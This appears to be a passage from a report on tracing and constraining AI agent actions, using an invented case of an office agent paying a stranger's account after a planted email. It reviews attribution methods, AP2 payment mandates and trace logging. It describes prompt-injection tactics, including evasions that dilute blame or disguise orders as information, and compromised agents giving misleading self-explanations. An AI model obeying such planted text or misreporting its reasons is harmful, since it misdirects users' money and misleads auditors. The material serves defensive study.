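If a missing label lets the stranger's account number through, Dana's firm will probably find out when Hallam Print asks why it hasn't been paid. If the firm saved the whole context that the model read before calling the payment tool, an investigator can search it for the account number and trace the number to the stranger's email. But the context also contains Hallam Print's real number, on the March invoice, and nothing in the file shows why the model used the stranger's number instead. The January memory note, a tool description or a second email may have caused that choice.

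*LMLineage* (2026), a proposal for tracing what agents do, says operators today can't answer the basic question of which input sentences caused which output sentences. Source labels don't answer it, because a cautious labelling system lists everything that could have influenced a reply. To find out what did influence it, an investigator has to rerun the model on altered contexts, which is possible only if the firm kept the exact text and the model's version and settings.

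### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest experiment is called leave-one-out. Let v(S) be the probability that the model makes the payment when the context contains the set of texts S. If T is the full set, the score of text i is:

score(i) = v(T) − v(T without i)

Suppose the context contains both the stranger's email (A) and a copy forwarded by a colleague (B). The model makes the payment with probability 0.95 if it reads either or both, and 0.05 if it reads neither. When the investigator removes A, the model still reads B, so A scores 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. B also scores 0 when only B is removed. The test therefore attributes the payment to neither email, although removing both would lower its probability to 0.05.

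Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this mistake. The investigator starts without either email, adds them one at a time, and averages each email's contribution over both orders.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |
| B, then A | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The two values add up to 0.90, the whole difference the emails make. For n texts, the formula is:

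φ(i) = Σ [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R) ]

The sum runs over every set R of texts that doesn't include i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the texts in R come before i.

Shapley values can be the same in two cases that need different repairs. Suppose email A claims Hallam Print now collects its money through a company called Orbis, and email B gives an account number for Orbis. The probability of the payment is 0.95 if the model reads both emails and 0.05 otherwise. Each email again gets a Shapley value of 0.45, but this time blocking either one would have prevented the payment, while in the first case the firm had to block both. Leave-one-out scores do distinguish the cases, because each email scores 0.90 here and scored zero in the first case. An investigator should keep the probabilities from every run as well as the final scores.

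### Searching a long context

With 200 passages there are 2²⁰⁰ combinations, so nobody can compute exact Shapley values for a real context. Software usually samples a limited number of random orders of the passages, but even that is slow because each step runs the model on a long text. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search by scoring groups of passages.

To find the five most influential passages among 200, TracLLM, a method by Wang and colleagues, starts with eight groups of 25. It scores each group as a single text, keeps the five highest-scoring groups and splits each in half, repeating this until every remaining group is one passage. To score a group, it measures how much the group contributes when the texts are added in different orders. A passage that works only together with another contributes nothing when it is added before the other, so TracLLM averages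 only the highest fifth of each group's contributions. It then runs the search with three scoring methods and takes the highest score for each passage.

The main test used three sets of documents, whose average lengths ranged from about 10,600 to 18,400 words, cut into 100-word passages. The researchers inserted an instruction that made Llama 3.1 8B give a wrong answer of their choice, repeating it five times at random places. Each method then had to name five passages as the cause of that answer.

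| Method | Named passages that contained planted text | Planted passages found | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17–21% | 13–18% | 3–8 minutes |
| Shapley, 20 random orders | 93–98% | 77–82% | 28–71 minutes |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 77–84% | 6–11 minutes |

Leave-one-out failed, as in the worked example, because four copies remained whenever it removed one. TracLLM was about as accurate as ordinary Shapley sampling and much faster, but it ran on a server with four A100 graphics processors, which a small firm would have to rent.

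An attacker who writes to Dana's firm is more likely to send one email than five. When the researchers planted the instruction only once, TracLLM found 93% of the passages containing it, but only 24% of the passages it listed contained it, because it always lists five. The investigator can check the list by deleting all five passages and running the model again. In tests with three planted copies, deleting the listed passages cut the attack's success rate from 77–96% to 3% or less. The check confirms that the cause is on the list, but she still has to work out which passage it was.

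Most of these tests involved answers to questions. The test closest to an agent's actions used a medical-records agent with 50 stored experiences in its context, three of them poisoned. TracLLM found 98% to 100% of the poisoned experiences.

Wang and colleagues also prove that TracLLM finds the responsible texts, but the proof assumes that the list is long enough to hold them all and that the output appears either exactly when all of them are present or exactly when at least one is. A payment with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 fits neither pattern exactly. Neither does a payment that could be triggered by the stranger's email alone or by two other documents together. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof for a case like Dana's.

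### A test before the payment

Eleven minutes is a reasonable wait when the money has already gone, but Dana won't wait that long for every invoice. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) runs a much smaller experiment before each tool call takes effect. It tests only whether the call depends on the user's request or on the influence of outside text, without trying to identify the responsible passage.

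The agent needs the invoice to know the amount, so AttriGuard has a second model rewrite the outside text instead of deleting it. The rewrite keeps the facts but reduces the text's power to direct the agent. The model turns structured data into ordinary sentences, and it turns "you should send the report" into a statement that, according to the text, someone should send the report. A stricter setting also weakens justifications, for example by changing a claim that a payment is required to a claim that it is relevant.

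The agent's own model then repeats the current step using the rewritten text, with its earlier actions unchanged. If it proposes the same tool with the same inputs, the call goes ahead. If it proposes the same tool with different inputs, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task. If it doesn't propose the tool, AttriGuard blocks the call.

In principle, the quantity of interest is the change in the logarithm of the call's probability:

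control effect(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of call c with the original text, and p₀(c) is its probability with text that informs the agent without steering it. The control effect is about 2.9 if the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05, but only about 0.05 if it falls from 0.95 to 0.90. These probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so AttriGuard only checks whether the call still appears in one replay.

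He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four models. They left out attacks that only changed an answer's text, and tasks in which the user tells the agent to do whatever a document asks. None of the standard attacks succeeded. The table gives results for two of the models, with completion measured without attacks and time measured under attack.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash: tasks completed | Time | Llama 3.3 70B: tasks completed | Time |
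|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 58% | 11 s | 60% | 14 s |
| AttriGuard | 67% | 32 s | 54% | 41 s |
| CaMeL | 38% | 165 s | 37% | 105 s |

The rise with Gemini is odd for a defence that can only block calls. One possible reason is that AttriGuard also tells the agent to issue independent tool calls together. With Llama, the travel tasks had the largest drop, about 20 percentage points. These tasks can need up to 18 tool calls, and each legitimate call has to pass its own replay. The researchers suggest asking the user about a flagged call instead of blocking it.

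In another test, attackers with full knowledge of AttriGuard and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama, compared with 25% to 82% for the rival defences. Allowing 500 attempts with Gemini didn't raise the success rate against AttriGuard. But 6.6% of 61 is four cases, so the true rate for attacks of this kind could be as high as 16%.

All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attackers mentioned that more information was available there instead of ordering the agent to go. Because visiting the site could plausibly help with the user's task, the agent also proposed it in the replay. The stranger's email could work similarly. If it only announces new bank details, the rewriting would keep the account number, and the agent would probably use it in both the original run and the replay. Because Dana did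 ask for the payment, AttriGuard would be unlikely to flag it.

*ActGuard* (September 2026) handles unexpected and expected tool choices differently. If the agent chooses a tool that the task didn't call for, *ActGuard* hides passages one at a time to find which ones made that choice more likely. If the tool is expected, it traces inputs such as addresses and recipients back to the tool results they came from. Someone still has to decide whether an email from a stranger is an acceptable source for an account number.

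### One payment, two questions

A removal test gives different answers depending on what the investigator counts as the outcome. With invented probabilities for Dana's case:

| Context | Agent makes a payment | Agent pays the stranger's account |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Without the stranger's email | 0.95 | 0 |
| Without Dana's request | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The email's causal score is zero for the agent making a payment and 0.90 for the payment going to that account. An investigator who asked only why the agent used the payment tool would conclude that the email was harmless.

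*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, September 2026) makes the question about an action part of the attribution task. One kind of question concerns the policy basis of an action, meaning the rule that governed it. Another concerns the provenance of a parameter, meaning the step that first established a value such as an account number. In the paper's example, an airline's agent cancels a booking. The decision to cancel is based on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the booking number comes from the customer's original request.

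The two questions lead to different repairs. If the agent paid 412 euros without asking Dana, its basis was the rule that it must ask only above 1,000 euros, which it followed correctly. The account number was wrong, so the firm should restrict where account numbers may come from. If the agent had instead paid 4,120 euros to the right account because an email claimed that a manager had approved it, tighter control of account numbers would not have helped, and the firm would need a better way to verify approvals. An investigator who relied on a single ranking of the most influential texts could easily choose the wrong repair.

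Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 such questions about simulated customer-service and office tasks, including questions about failures and unsafe behaviour. Their method never reruns the model that acted. It shows the record to a small open model and offers it a choice between the action the agent took and an alternative that omits whatever the question is about. For the account number, the alternative is to act without committing to that number. The method then gives each word i in the record a weight:

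w(i) = a(i) × exp(R(i) / τ)

The value a(i) measures how sensitive the small model's choice is to that word, R(i) measures how similar the word is to the question, and τ sets the balance between the two. The method combines the words' weights into a score for each step in the record. Three small models do this separately. If they agree on the top-scoring step, the method accepts it. Otherwise, a fourth model chooses among their leading candidates.

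On 1,041 test questions, the method found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole record. It took about 7 seconds per question, while Claude took 14. The method did better on questions about policy basis, scoring 86% to Claude's 54%, but much worse on questions about where a parameter came from, scoring 37% to Claude's 68%.

In 73% of its mistakes about parameters, the method chose a step that repeated the value instead of the one that introduced it. In one case, an agent found a postcode in a customer's old order and used it to update another order, and the method named the update as the source. In Dana's firm, the same mistake would be naming the agent's own draft payment as the source instead of the stranger's email. Using the fourth model more often and giving it more candidates raised the score to 52%, still well below Claude's.

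Identifying the right source is also partly a matter of judgement. Reviewers flagged 17.6% of the questions because another source was plausible, and then agreed on an answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method traces what is visible in the record and doesn't establish what happened inside the acting model. Their results support this, since some small models that were worse at predicting the agent's action were better at finding the annotated source. The method is a quick way to find the relevant lines in a long record, but investigators still need removal tests to show that one of those lines caused the action.

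### Asking the model for its reasons

A simpler alternative is to ask the agent why it paid that account, or to read the reasoning it wrote at the time. *TRACE* (2026), a method for debugging agents, relies on that written reasoning to identify the sources behind a decision. This takes little effort and is often good enough for an honest mistake, such as quoting an outdated help page.

An agent's own explanation of its action is much weaker evidence when somebody may have planted text, because that text can shape the explanation too. He et al. consider self-explanations unsafe because a compromised model can produce a plausible justification for a harmful action. For example, an agent that took bank details from a stranger's email might report that it used "the supplier's current bank details", repeating the email's claim.

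Wang and colleagues tested a simple version of the problem by asking GPT-4o to cite the passages that had led to an answer. On one set of questions with planted false facts, 88% of the passages it cited were planted. When the planted passages also included an instruction not to cite them, the figure fell to 50%. On another set, it fell from 77% to 37%. Using a second model to explain the first one's behaviour doesn't solve this if the second model also reads the planted text.

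The investigator can still use the explanation to decide where to look. If the agent reports that it relied on the March invoice, she can remove the invoice and see whether the payment changes.

### What a rerun can miss

A model can give different outputs for the same input. In tests by He and colleagues, outputs occasionally differed even under settings meant to make them identical, which the researchers attributed mainly to providers sending requests to different machines or configurations. Suppose an agent makes a certain payment in 60% of runs. It will skip the payment in the other 40% even if nothing changes, so if an investigator removes a suspect email and the payment disappears in one rerun, that shows very little. The investigator needs perhaps 20 runs with the email and 20 without it, which is enough to detect a fall in the payment rate from 95% to 5%. Detecting a fall from 95%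 to 85% could take well over 100 runs of each.

Attribution is harder with closed models. When a model doesn't provide probabilities, TracLLM can instead compare the wording of each new answer with the original one, and this worked about as well with GPT-4o-mini as the usual method did with open models. But the provider may have retired the version that made the payment, in which case a rerun would only show what a newer model would do. The provider may also add system messages that the firm has never seen.

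The investigator also has to choose where to restart the run. If the agent copied the stranger's account number into its own notes before paying, removing the email from the last step changes nothing, because the notes still contain the number. Restarting from the beginning removes the copy too, but small differences in planning can then add up until the two runs are no longer comparable. AttriGuard avoids this drift by keeping earlier actions fixed, so any influence already present in those actions stays in the replay.

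An attacker who expects an investigation can repeat the instruction so that each copy gets a smaller share of the blame. If any one of ten copies is enough to cause the action, each would have a Shapley value of only 0.09. Wang and colleagues therefore delete the top five passages and search again, repeating this until the output changes. With ten planted copies, this took about two rounds and found 80% of the planted passages. An attacker can also write the passage to look like ordinary information, as the successful attacks on AttriGuard did, and it won't look like an order even if the search finds it.

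### Cause and authority

In the invented figures for Dana's case, removing her request lowers the chance that the agent pays the stranger from 0.90 to 0.05. By that measure, her request caused the fraud almost as much as the stranger's email did. The scores can't show that only Dana was entitled to give the agent instructions.

A guard that blocked every call strongly influenced by outside text would also block payments to honest suppliers. Hallam Print's invoice, for example, determines the amount of the payment, as it should. The full title of *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) refers to causal signals that make legitimate tool use look like an attack, and the title of *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) also distinguishes what induces an action from what authorises it.

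He and colleagues leave out requests to carry out a document's instructions because causal attribution can't verify whether the document is genuine. In the invoice case, a removal test can show that the stranger's email caused the money to go to the wrong account. To show that Dana never agreed to that account, the firm needs a record, made before the payment, of what she approved.

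## Signed payment mandates: tying an action to what the user approved

A record of what Dana approved would help the shop and the bank as well as her firm. They can't tell from an agent's payment request whether Dana asked for it, the model acted on a stranger's email, or a router changed the amount. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, today's payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. A signed reply from the model's provider wouldn't solve this, because it shows what the model produced, not what Dana wanted.

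The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, tries to supply this record through mandates, signed statements of what a user has allowed an agent to buy and pay. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The first version covered only purchases the user confirms at the time. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases made while the user is absent and replaced the original three mandates with two.

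### What each mandate fixes

A Checkout Mandate shows the shop which order the user has approved. A Payment Mandate shows the companies that handle the money what they may charge. Each can be closed, covering one final order, or open, setting limits for an order the agent has yet to find.

| Mandate | What it fixes | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed Checkout | One final order | The user, or the agent if the user is absent | The shop |
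| Open Checkout | Permitted shops and items, and which agent may use it | The user | The shop |
| Closed Payment | Payee, amount, payment method and the order it pays for | The user, or the agent if the user is absent | The wallet provider, card network and payment processor |
| Open Payment | Limits such as a maximum amount and permitted payees, and which agent may use it | The user | The same companies |

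The "user's" signature can come from either of two keys. Dana might hold a credential in her phone's wallet, which signs after she confirms. Or the company that provides the agent signs with its own key, and shops have to trust that company to ask her first. The second method avoids issuing credentials to every user, but it is weaker evidence that Dana herself agreed.

Dana gives her approval on a screen that shows her the terms and asks her to confirm, for example with a fingerprint. AP2 calls this screen a trusted surface, and its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, forbids using a language model in this part of the system. A separate wallet app would also avoid the problem with Claude's Dispatch feature, whose approval buttons appeared on a page that a browser extension could control.

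The two mandates have to refer to the same order. The shop therefore signs the final order, and the software computes a hash of the signed copy, which the specification calls checkout_jwt. Both closed mandates contain that hash, under different names:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = SHA-256(checkout_jwt)

SHA-256 is the default hash function. Any later change to the order breaks the match.

Purchases made while the user is absent need further links. Each open mandate contains the agent's public key, so another program can't use it. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the open one it relies on, so the agent can't later claim broader permission. The open Payment Mandate can also include a hash of the open Checkout Mandate, which ties the payment to that shopping task.

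The shop doesn't need to see the payment details, and the card network doesn't need to see the shopping list. In a dispute, an investigator can use the shared hash to match the payment details to the shopping list, if someone has kept both. The specification lets others decide how long to keep them.

### A toner cartridge for at most 200 euros

AP2's documentation describes a purchase with a 200-dollar cap, one permitted shop and a one-hour limit. Suppose Dana sets similar limits for a toner cartridge that is out of stock at Hallam Print's online shop. She wants to buy one as soon as it is back in stock, within the next hour and for no more than 200 euros. She approves the open mandates and goes to lunch.

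Twenty minutes later the cartridge is available for 180 euros. The shop signs the order, and the agent signs the closed mandates. The wallet provider checks the signatures and confirms that the amount and payee are within Dana's limits. It then issues a payment token, which the shop can charge. The shop checks the order against its own copy and Dana's limits, and the payment processor checks that the token belongs to that order. The shop and the processor then each sign a receipt.

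The table shows what would happen if something changed along the way.

| Change | Accepted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An intermediary raises the amount in a signed mandate from 180 to 195 euros | No | The signature no longer matches |
| The agent signs a payment of 240 euros | No | The amount is above the cap |
| The agent names another shop as payee | No | The shop isn't on Dana's list |
| Someone uses the payment approval for a different order | No | The order has a different hash |
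| The agent tries to buy the cartridge after two hours | No | The open mandates have expired |
| Hallam Print raises the price to 199 euros before signing the order | Yes | The price is still under the cap |
| A router changes the delivery address before the shop signs the order | Yes | No standard limit covers the address |

Changing the address is probably the most useful change for a thief. AP2 defines only two standard limits for an open Checkout Mandate, one on which shops are permitted and one on which items. If a router alters the address in the model's tool call, the shop will sign an order with the wrong address, the agent will sign the mandates, and all the hashes will match. The shop or the card issuer may have its own fraud checks. AP2 also lets developers define new limits, so Dana's firm could add one for addresses. A verifier has to reject a mandate that contains a limit it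 doesn't recognise, which is a sensible default, but if the agent leaves a limit out, nothing restricts that part of the order.

The cap also applies to each payment separately, so two orders of 180 euros would each be under 200 but together cost Dana's firm 360. Under AP2, the agent is not supposed to sign a second order unless it receives a receipt showing that the first one failed. The payment companies "may" reject a duplicate but don't have to. It is odd to rely on the agent for this when, according to AP2's documentation, developers should treat every agent as a potential attacker. The documentation suggests keeping the signing key behind ordinary code that checks each mandate first, as a careful developer would. Requiring the payment companies to check for duplicates would be safer still.

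Even the cap can be wrong if two companies interpret the number in different units. The documentation defines the maximum in cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50. If the agent's software writes 20000 for 200 euros and the wallet provider's software reads it as 20,000 euros, the cap is a hundred times too high.

### Approving an order or a set of limits

If Dana stays at her desk, she sees the final order before she signs it and can notice the wrong address, the higher price or a second cartridge. According to AP2's specification, an ordinary online checkout would often work as well here, because the shop can deal directly with the screen where she confirms.

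When the user is away, her signature covers only the limits she set. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a consumer who, by asking for a holiday under $3,000, approves a budget but not every choice the agent makes. The standard it reports on records the terms an agent accepts before a purchase and blocks riskier choices until a person approves them. AP2 has a weaker version of this, in which a shop that can't tell whether an order fits the user's limits can return an error, and the agent may then ask the user to return and approve the final order.

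The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. A short expiry limits the damage from a stolen or misused mandate and makes the user's approval more meaningful. If Dana allows one cartridge within the hour, she can roughly foresee the purchase. If she allows the agent to spend 1,000 euros on office supplies over the next year, she has agreed to something closer to Claude's "Act without asking" mode, with a spending limit.

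### A camera for 50 dollars

A mandate can constrain the agent properly only if its limits are right, and the agent drafts those limits. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a seller influences the draft. In the test, the user asks for one camera costing no more than $50 and then leaves the agent to buy it.

In this test, part of the agent is supposed to raise an alarm if the proposed limits are looser than the user's request, but it depends on a prompt that a software release has weakened. The seller claims in its product terms that a $50 purchase may need approval for up to $80. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who receives the money, and the approval screen describes both as headroom for the checkout. The user sees no warning, trusts the explanation and approves. The seller then charges $80, and every signature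 is valid.

The seller didn't have to forge or alter anything after signing. The system lacked a fixed rule comparing the draft with the user's request. Aviv and colleagues recommend putting such a rule in ordinary software outside the model. A seller's text could then be used to supply a price but never to justify a higher maximum. The approval screen should show the exact maximum, state plainly if there is no restriction on the payee, and block signing if the maximum exceeds the user's limit.

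The last of these repairs needs a reliable copy of the user's limit. AP2 relies on the shopping agent to work out what the user wants, and the user stated the 50-dollar limit only in conversation with that agent. If the agent reports the limit as 80 dollars, the approval screen will show no conflict. The user would have to enter the limit on the trusted surface, or the software would have to save the original request somewhere the agent can't change it.

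Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2 and rated eight as high, assuming the developer had added no defences. The threat behind the seller's misleading terms scored 7.2 out of 10, just above the threshold of 7 for "high". The researchers used their own test systems because they found no complete public deployment of AP2, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

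### What the signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone used a particular key to approve particular terms. That could have been a thief using Dana's phone, or the agent's provider signing without asking her properly. AP2's specification lists the checks to perform in a dispute, but it claims too much when it concludes that the mandates can then serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". The signature covers the data in the mandate, but the screen might have shown something else, or shown the right figures with a misleading explanation, as in the camera case. Aviv and colleagues therefore want the trusted surface to sign only the exact data it displayed. Even then, the signature would not show whether Dana read it.

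The signature also doesn't show what text shaped the offer. A hidden sentence on a web page might lead the agent to choose a worse product from a permitted shop, and the mandate would look the same as if the agent had compared the products honestly. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested attacks on a shopping agent built on the first version of AP2, likewise concluded that correct signatures don't make the information behind a mandate trustworthy.

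A signed mandate could make Dana's position worse. AP2 began with card payments and lists bank transfers as a later step, but suppose the firm used a similar mandate for the March invoice. The agent reads the stranger's email and drafts a payment of 412 euros to "Hallam Print", with the stranger's account number. Dana recognises the name and the amount, doesn't know the supplier's account number, and approves. The firm now has a signed record that she agreed to pay the stranger. Without a mandate, the firm could have argued that she never approved that account, but the signed record may give the bank good grounds to refuse a refund. The approval screen should therefore warn Dana about any account number that isn't in the firm's ledger of approved suppliers.

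According to its documentation, AP2 assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and relies on the limits to keep the damage small. The design achieves that narrower aim fairly well. If the stranger's email had misled the agent while it was buying toner, the agent could not have paid the stranger, and each accepted payment would have cost the firm at most 200 euros.

### Checking the protocol and its code

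Other researchers have looked for places where every step is valid and the transaction as a whole is wrong. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, built mathematical models of AP2 and three competing protocols, and used a program called Tamarin to search for such cases. Many of the properties they tested have this form, simplified here for a payment:

payment(γ) at time i ⇒ approval(γ) at some earlier time j < i

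The symbol γ stands for details such as the payer, the payee, the amount and the order. The rule requires every payment to have an earlier approval with the same details. If Dana approved a payment to Hallam Print and the money goes to someone else, the rule fails. Tamarin searches for any sequence of messages, including repeated and simultaneous ones, that breaks the rule. The Tamarin model includes cases where the agent misbehaves, whatever the cause.

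The researchers examined 86 cases across the four protocols. They reproduced 46 that were already known or used to calibrate the models, and found 40 new inconsistencies. These are gaps in the written rules, and a careful developer may already have closed some in practice. The researchers confirmed ten representative findings with demonstrations or traces based on code or data formats.

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) found 14 flaws in the sample code for version 0.2, in areas such as login checks and duplicate use of payment tokens. In one test, a shop's server answered a client that hadn't identified itself. Developers often start from sample code, even though it isn't a product. The paper traces three of the flaws to the specification and says, among other things, that AP2 doesn't enforce restrictions on payees. This claim seems too strong for the current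 specification, which requires verifiers to check any list of permitted payees in the mandate. But the list is optional, and the agent had left it out in the camera case.

### Mastercard's scheme and the state of adoption

The card networks started with the agent's identity. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in April 2025 (Vorniceanu, 2026, *The road to agentic commerce*). It gives an agent a special token tied to one user, and agents must be registered and verified before they can use the network. AP2 takes nearly the opposite approach. It tries to limit what an agent can do without having to trust it, and lets shops decide whether to deal only with known agents.

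Registration would help a bank find the company behind a misbehaving agent and block it. But Dana's agent could be registered and verified and still be misled by an email, so registration can't replace a record of what she approved. Mastercard has also worked with Google on such a record, called Verifiable Intent. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes it as a log of what an agent was told to do and when, designed to work with AP2.

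Both designs now belong to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group known for passkeys. According to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*, members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a second group on how agents identify themselves. A common standard is more likely with both large card networks involved than it would have been under Google alone.

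Actual use is harder to find. Vorniceanu cites the research firm Forrester, which said in late 2025 that payments started and completed by agents alone did not yet exist. By October 2026, Mastercard was promoting a product called Agent Pay for Machines in *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026). Jiang and colleagues write that x402, a competitor of AP2, has reported more than 75 million transactions in 30 days, but Aviv and colleagues still found no complete public AP2 system in 2026. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a winning protocol, because there probably won't be just one.

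Because several standards are in use, a purchase may go through without a mandate. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) lets agents shop at online stores. Its August 2026 version includes AP2 as an optional extension that applies only if both the store and the shopping platform declare support. In another agent protocol, a mismatch between the two sides can silently turn off AP2's checks, a related danger that Aviv and colleagues rate as high. A firm that relies on mandates should therefore have its wallet provider refuse any agent payment without one.

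### Deletions, code releases and shared files

According to AP2's documentation, its model of authorisation "could be applied more generally in the future", and AP2 allows others to define new kinds of mandate. The user would still approve stated terms on a trusted surface, the agent would present the signed approval, and the service performing the action would check it and return a receipt.

File sharing looks like the easiest case. A mandate could specify the file, the recipient, whether the recipient may edit it, and an expiry date. If Google Drive had required such a mandate, LayerX's extension could not have used Claude to share a file with an outsider, because the user had not signed a mandate naming that outsider.

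For a code release, the mandate could contain a hash of the exact version, and the store that publishes the software would check it. A maintainer who had to sign for the bad version of Amazon's Q extension could have stopped the intruder's prompt, but only by reading the changes. Otherwise, the release would have gone out with a valid approval as well as a valid package signature.

Deletions are harder than payments to limit in advance. A cap of 200 euros limits the loss from one payment, but a cap of 50 files doesn't limit the loss from a deletion, since one of the files may be the only copy of a contract. A bank can sometimes recover a payment, but nobody can restore a file that has no backup. The user should probably approve the actual list of files to be deleted, and the storage service should keep those files for some weeks afterwards.

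Someone also has to check the mandates. With payments, the wallet provider and the card network can do this because they already stand between the agent and the money. An agent that manages files or code often has direct permission to delete or publish, so the storage service or code host would have to start requiring mandates to prevent the agent from acting without one.

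## Logs: what is recorded and what rules require

A signed mandate shows what Dana approved. If the agent pays the stranger without asking her, no mandate exists, and her firm has to reconstruct the payment from the agent's log. The main open conventions for such logs omit the text the model read unless a developer turns on recording for it. Even then, the log has no field for who wrote each passage.

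### A trace of the invoice payment

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software from different companies a common format for logs and measurements. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and named fields. Each span has an identifier and usually includes the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. Software uses these identifiers to assemble the spans of one run into a trace.

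OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out the fields for calling a model, retrieving documents and running a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds a span for the agent's whole run. Some fields are required or recommended, while "opt-in" fields stay empty unless somebody turns them on.

The table applies these conventions to Dana's invoice, in a simplified and invented trace.

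| Span | Parent | Filled in by default, if available | Opt-in | No standard field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent run | None | Agent's name and version, conversation ID | System prompt, messages | Who started the run |
| 2. First model call | 1 | Model, token counts, reply ID | System prompt, Dana's message, memory note, tool definitions, call to the mail tool | Who wrote each passage |
| 3. Mail search | 1 | Tool's name and description, call ID | Search terms, emails found | Who sent each email |
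| 4. Retrieval | 3 | Mailbox ID | Query, each document's ID and relevance score | Who wrote each document |
| 5. Second model call | 1 | Same as span 2 | Same as span 2, plus the emails and the payment call | Which passage led to the payment |
| 6. Payment | 1 | Tool's name and description, call ID | Payee, amount, account numbers, result | Where the account number came from, whether Dana approved it |

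With the default settings, the firm would learn that its agent searched the mail and, a few seconds later, used the payment tool. It would have to get the account number from the bank.

If the firm switched on every opt-in field, its logs would contain the messages in the order the model received them, each with its role. An investigator needs this record for a removal test, but it wouldn't distinguish the grammar extension's line from Dana's own words. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, which lists the available fields, has none for a passage's author. A developer can add one, but other companies' software won't be set up to fill it in or read it.

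The log normally includes the description of each tool the agent used. Descriptions of all the tools available to the agent go in an opt-in field, which the conventions advise against filling by default because it can be large. If a sentence in the currency converter's description had influenced the payment, the default log would omit it, because the agent never ran the converter.

The log need only record an ID and a relevance score for each retrieved document. The firm can use the ID to find the stranger's email if it is still in the mailbox, but not if someone has deleted it.

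A log can also follow the conventions and still omit a router. When a request passes through an intermediary, the server-address field should identify the server behind it, if the software knows that server's address. The token count may still provide a clue that a router was involved, as it did with the relays that reported thousands of extra input tokens.

Even a saved prompt may not be exactly what the model read. OpenTelemetry lets developers shorten messages or run their own code on them before logging them, for example to remove personal details. If that code changes the text, the log should contain the changed version. This is a reasonable way to protect privacy, but an investigator would have to know that the text was changed.

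The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* sends readers to a new repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and says the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. A later release of the conventions could add a field for authors. Wang's company sells a gateway that exports such traces, but Wang acknowledges that a gateway can't record searches or tools that run inside the application. A firm that logs only at the gateway would therefore miss much of the trace above.

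### When the tool runs somewhere else

Dana's mail tool may run on an MCP server that another company operates. That server and the firm's application then each produce spans, which go into separate traces by default, according to Langfuse, a company whose software displays traces. An investigator at Dana's firm would see the application call the mail tool, and someone at the other company would see a search, but nothing in the traces would link the two events.

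The application can join them by sending its trace and span identifiers with the request. A finalised Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal describes where to put these identifiers, in a part of the request called "_meta", so that different programs use the same names for them. According to Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*, version 2 of the official MCP package passes the identifiers on without extra code.

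This makes it much easier to follow a request between companies, but it doesn't identify the people whose text travelled with it. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists fields for the method, the session, the protocol version and the address of a resource such as a file. It also includes a method servers use to announce that their list of tools has changed. A trace could therefore show that the converter's operator announced a change in April, but not what instructions for the model the new description contained.

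The identifiers aren't signatures either. They show which spans claim to belong together, and each company still writes its own half of the record.

### How PROV would name the author

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model for this kind of record in 2013. PROV, as the model is known, has three basic parts. An entity is a thing, such as an email or an account number. An activity is something that happens over time, such as a model call. An agent is whoever bears some responsibility, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. (The word is broader here than "AI agent".)

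In PROV's notation, the missing links in the fraudulent payment could look like this:

```
wasAttributedTo(email_17, unknown_sender)
used(model_call_2, email_17)
wasGeneratedBy(payment_call, model_call_2)
wasDerivedFrom(account_number, email_17)
wasAssociatedWith(model_call_2, office_agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(office_agent, Dana)
```

The first line gives the email's author, as far as the firm knows. The next two record that the second model call read the email and produced the payment call. The fourth shows that the account number came from the email, and the last two link the model call to the office agent and the agent to Dana.

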